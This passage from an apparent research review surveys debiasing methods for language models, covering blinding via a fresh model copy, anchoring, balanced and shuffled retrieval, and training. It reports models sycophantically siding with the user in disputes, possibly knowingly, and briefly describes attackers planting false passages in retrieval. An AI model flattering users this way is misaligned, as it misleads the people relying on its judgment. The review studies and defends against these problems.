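The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, in which "yes" was always the favourable answer. Writing each decision for every combination of two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

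For each prompt, Christian and Mazor compared the log odds of "yes" with those for the blinded version. The table shows the average absolute difference.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

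Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest, even though it was the most direct request for the blinded answer. In the last row, the prompt told the model to consider only a correctly redacted version that was already in the conversation. The original was still in the context, and the answers remained far from the blinded ones.

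These distances are large, but they don't show how many decisions changed. A distance of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. That could raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, or lower a 99.99% chance to 99.5%, a change that hardly matters. Some of the distance may also come from adding any sentences at all, since extra wording can shift an answer regardless of its meaning.

The instructions did better at reducing the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black applicants. The redacted version left no detectable difference by race or gender. A model can treat groups equally and still be far from its blinded answers if an instruction makes it more willing to say "yes" to everyone. Equal treatment may be enough for someone worried about discrimination, but an instruction that shifts all of an agent's price estimates by the same amount hasn't solved the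 problem.

### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor's remedy is to let the model send a prompt to a new copy of itself that has none of the conversation in its context. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used this tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% of the time, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

The models also made mistakes when they wrote the redacted prompts. GPT-4.1 always left out explicit mentions of race and gender, but when told to ignore race and gender, it still used "he" or "she" in a third of its calls. Qwen did so in 78%. Some prompts left out the question, as if the new copy could see the earlier conversation.

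The researchers therefore supplied correct redactions and tested how the models used the fresh copy's answer. Both models nearly always adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and they showed no significant bias for or against any group.

If software can redact the prompt correctly, it could send only the redacted version and use that answer directly. The tool is more useful when nobody knows in advance what to remove. It also leaves a record of the redacted prompt, the fresh copy's answer and the final decision for developers to read.

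Christian and Mazor ran a similar test on 60 disputes, such as whether a roommate should wash the dishes right away. For each dispute, the prompts gave both sides' accounts in full and differed only in which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 and Qwen both strongly favoured the user. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user, but Qwen still heavily favoured the user whatever the instruction.

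A fresh copy of the model that saw the two sides only as "Person D" and "Person Q" also helped here, but only partly. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the seven-point gap doesn't establish that, because the model may have been combining the copy's verdict with its own already slanted reading of the dispute.

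### When the document is also the evidence

Software can usually delete an applicant's race from a loan application without losing anything the decision needs, because race is irrelevant to whether the applicant can repay. In retrieved documents, the information that might bias a judgment is often harder to separate from the information the judgment needs. Suppose an agent has to value a used car from a listing that gives the mileage, the service history and an asking price of $14,000. Software can delete the price and have a fresh copy of the model value the car from the rest. But if the user wants to know what such cars usually sell for, the prices in the listings are the evidence, and an agent that couldn't see them couldn't answer.

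Forensic work has the same limit. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* concerns deaths from a single gunshot wound. Investigators often need to know the circumstances of such a death to decide its manner, such as suicide or homicide, even though this information can bias them.

Several kinds of retrieved document cause similar problems for an agent:

- **Sources.** Deleting an author's nationality would have prevented DeepSeek's odd scores for "a person from China". Deleting every source would also hide the difference between a medical journal and an advertisement.
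- **Arguments.** Nobody can remove the politics from a conservative book and keep its case against gun control.
- **Wording.** A company's "77% retention" is both a fact and a frame. Restating it with the 23% churn keeps the fact, so here a rewrite works better than a deletion.

Redacting a document also requires reading it. If the agent does this itself, the price is already in its context. A separate model can do it, but its summary may still reflect the price, for example by calling an expensive car "well kept". A fresh copy of the model has the same training as the original, so removing a company's name won't help much if the model can recognise the company from its products.

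### Answering before reading

If an examiner will eventually need a biasing detail, a laboratory can at least delay it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which a handwriting expert studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's writing. Examiners start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

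Forming an opinion first protects people from bad advice, but it also makes them use good advice less. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2012), Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Participants who saw only those estimates were more accurate than participants who could form their own first, because the latter gave their own opinions too much weight.

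A model's first answer may not protect it from later suggestions at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always abandoned its own price for the T-shirt when a user challenged it with another plausible price.

A developer can get around this by collecting the no-document baseline in a separate session and letting software combine it with the document's figure. Suppose the model's own price is $57, a document suggests $70, and the source's record justifies a weight of 0.3. The software then calculates

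$$0.7 \times 57 + 0.3 \times 70 = 60.9$$

and uses a price of $60.90. However persuasively the document presents its figure, it can't increase its own weight. The developer has to choose that weight, though, and the method is little use when the model's own estimate is a wild guess. It also works only for answers that software can average, which excludes most advice.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried a more flexible version in *Astute RAG*. The model first writes down what it already knows about the question, then compares this with the retrieved passages, keeping track of where each claim came from. In tests with Gemini and Claude models, this was the only one of the methods compared that did at least as well as answering without retrieval even when the search results were very poor. The tests measured correct answers to factual questions, so they show some protection from bad documents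 but not from anchoring or framing in particular.

### Balanced search results

Search results can also favor one side before the model reads them. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, cite one benchmark where about 58.5% of results took the supporting side, and another where searches covered every perspective only 40% of the time. Ordinary methods for varying results may not help. They avoid documents with similar meanings, so they may leave out one of two reviews that disagree about a hotel's breakfast in nearly the same words.

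Agrawal and colleagues built a system that labels each document with the opinions in it before indexing, including each opinion's subject, strength and whether it is positive. They tested it on posts by online sellers and reviews of three hotels. To measure balance, they compared the opinions in the retrieved documents with those in the whole collection using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if half the reviews in a collection score +20 and half score −20, but 80% of those a search returns are positive, 30% of the results would have to move 40 points to match the collection, so the distance is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

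The labels reduced this distance by 18% to 48%, depending on the collection. In a blind comparison of answers about the seller posts, five people preferred the answers based on labelled documents 79.2% of the time. The preference may not be due to balance, because the labels also raised the share of retrieved documents that mentioned the subject of the question from 24.8% to 35.4%. Coverage of different sizes of business fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, so a search can become more balanced in one respect and less in another.

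These measures don't show whether the balanced results changed a model's own judgment less than one-sided ones would have. Balance is also the wrong goal for questions with a correct answer. If nine good studies find that a treatment fails and one finds that it works, giving each side equal space would mislead the reader. Even showing views in the same proportions as the collection works only if the collection is fair, and a hotel could fill a collection of reviews with fake ones.

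### Shuffled order and separate readings

Shuffling doesn't require anyone to decide what a fair mixture is. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, had models rank the same list several times in different random orders and combined the rankings. The combined ranking was more accurate than a single one, including when the items were passages from a search. Shuffling doesn't change the documents' content, though, so a false price remains in every order. It also won't help an agent that stops after opening the first result, unless software shuffles the results page before the agent sees it.

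Another option is to give the model one document at a time, in separate sessions. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, where software collects the answers and keeps only what enough of them agree on. If an attacker plants one false passage among ten, that passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers. The method can guarantee a minimum accuracy as long as the attacker plants fewer passages than a certain limit.

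Reading documents separately has two weaknesses. The model can't connect facts across documents, such as a price on one page and a recall notice on another. Copies of one story would also each get a vote, whereas a model that reads them together could in principle detect their shared source. With separate readings, software would have to remove duplicates first, which is difficult when outlets have rewritten the story.

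### Asking the same judge more than once

Averaging several people's estimates usually cancels some of their errors. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler found that averaging two guesses from the same person also helps, though less. They asked factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a second person's guess would have. A second guess made three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because it depended less on the first.

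Averaging can't remove an error that every guess shares. If an anchor shifts every guess by $b$, and each guess also has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ guesses has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 10, one guess has a typical error of about 14, and the average of five has an error of about 11. Averaging even a thousand guesses can't bring the error below 10. Averaging 100 runs of an anchored prompt therefore gives a very precise answer that is still anchored.

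Jhang tested a version in which the model gives five estimates in a single response, each with a weight. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to estimate how likely it was that Tomasz, described as a keen birdwatcher, was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

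The format reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in another. When the anchor came from a random-number generator, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, so its answers went from almost copying the number to moving about a third of the way toward it. The index for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197, so a number that had barely affected its answers now moved them about a fifth of the way. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed so little anchoring when asked directly that the format had little to reduce.

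Jhang preregistered the study, but these two changes are descriptive results that Jhang did not formally confirm. Jhang used Qwen3 only as a benchmark and ran no formal tests on it. Of the 45 formal tests on the other five set-ups, 11 confirmed an effect, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful.

That one effect was harmful. Jhang told the models how a short story had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was close to 100%. The five-estimate format increased gpt-oss's error by about 10 points. A likely reason is that five estimates tend to spread out, and near 100% they can only spread downward. But this can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4 points.

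Later experiments in the same study separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights increased the error on probability problems by 2.75 points and widened the gap between positive and negative wordings by 3.88 points. Weighting the estimates instead of taking a plain average changed either figure by less than 0.1 points. The added error came from the model's extra estimates, and the method of averaging them made little difference. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 10.9 points to 19.3 when it gave five free estimates, but fell to 7.3 when it committed to one estimate before listing the others.

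### Random defaults and informed advice

Jhang also compared defaults that carry no information with advice that does. In 32 everyday decisions where switching options cost nothing, the model estimated how likely one option was to be the better one for a person. In some versions, this option was the existing arrangement or the preselected one, and someone had picked it at random. In others, an independent adviser had looked into the person's circumstances and recommended it.

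Informed advice had a large effect in all six set-ups, while the random labels had small average effects in several of them and no confirmed effect in any. This pattern is consistent with a sensible use of evidence, and it suggests that newer models can distinguish a recommendation from an arbitrary starting point when the prompt states the difference. But a real shop doesn't say that it chose its default at random. The models also judged somebody else's options and didn't buy anything, so an agent making a purchase could behave differently.

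The five-estimate format weakened the effect of advice on gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is a drawback when the advice is good.

### Training people and models

Training would be more convenient than any of these procedures if its effects lasted. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested computer games and videos that taught people about several biases, including anchoring. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months later. The videos helped less, perhaps because only the games gave people practice and personal feedback.

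Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training affects decisions when nobody reminds people of it. Business students worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who had played a debiasing game beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior option that the case first seemed to support. However, the course timetable, not random assignment, determined who played the game before the case, and the game addressed confirmation bias instead of anchoring.

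For models, the closest equivalent is the work on stereotypes by Raj and colleagues. They tested guided revision and also trained models on 500 examples of biased statements with worked corrections, plus 100 ordinary instructions. Training alone produced small and inconsistent gains. Combining it with revision worked best on Llama-3.1-8B, but revision alone worked best on the two larger models. The methods also reduced bias by up to 14.8 percentage points on types of stereotype that the examples hadn't covered.

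None of this tested anchoring or framing. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning on unanchored conversations reduced anchoring only slightly, and it didn't give the models feedback on their own mistakes, as the games did for people. Researchers could copy the games more closely by having a model estimate prices after seeing reliable documents or random numbers, telling it how much each should have moved its estimate, and training it on the difference.

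### The remedies compared

The last column shows whether a test used agents or retrieved documents, which is where developers would most need these remedies to work.

| Intervention | Result in people | Closest test on models | Agents with documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the bias | Little effect on anchors supplied by someone else | Unclear for anchoring, no effect on framing | No |
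| Considering the opposite | Reduced anchoring in car experts | Helped in a rule-finding game and on stereotypes | No |
| Giving both wordings | Listing pros and cons removed framing in medical choices | Changes of advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7% | No |
| Opening information cards | Smaller framing gap, but a weak design | Smaller gap in most models | Partly: one-line cards |
| Blinding | Prevents influence from the hidden detail, but hurt minority candidates in two hiring trials | A fresh copy's answer brought decisions close to the blinded ones | No |
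| Answering before reading | Protects against bad advice, but people then underuse good advice | Better factual answers when search results were poor | Documents, but no test of anchoring or framing |
| Balanced retrieval | People with strong views still favour the study they agree with | More balanced results, which readers preferred | Documents, but no test of the model's own judgment |
| Shuffling the order | Examiners favour the top result, so shuffling spreads the advantage | Combined rankings were more accurate | Passages, but no agents |
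| Judging documents separately | Averaging independent opinions usually helps | Limited the damage from planted passages | Passages, but no agents |
| Several estimates from one judge | A small gain, larger after three weeks | Less anchoring in Qwen3-8B, more in gpt-oss-120b | No |
| Training | Games reduced several biases for at least two months | Small gains on stereotypes | No |
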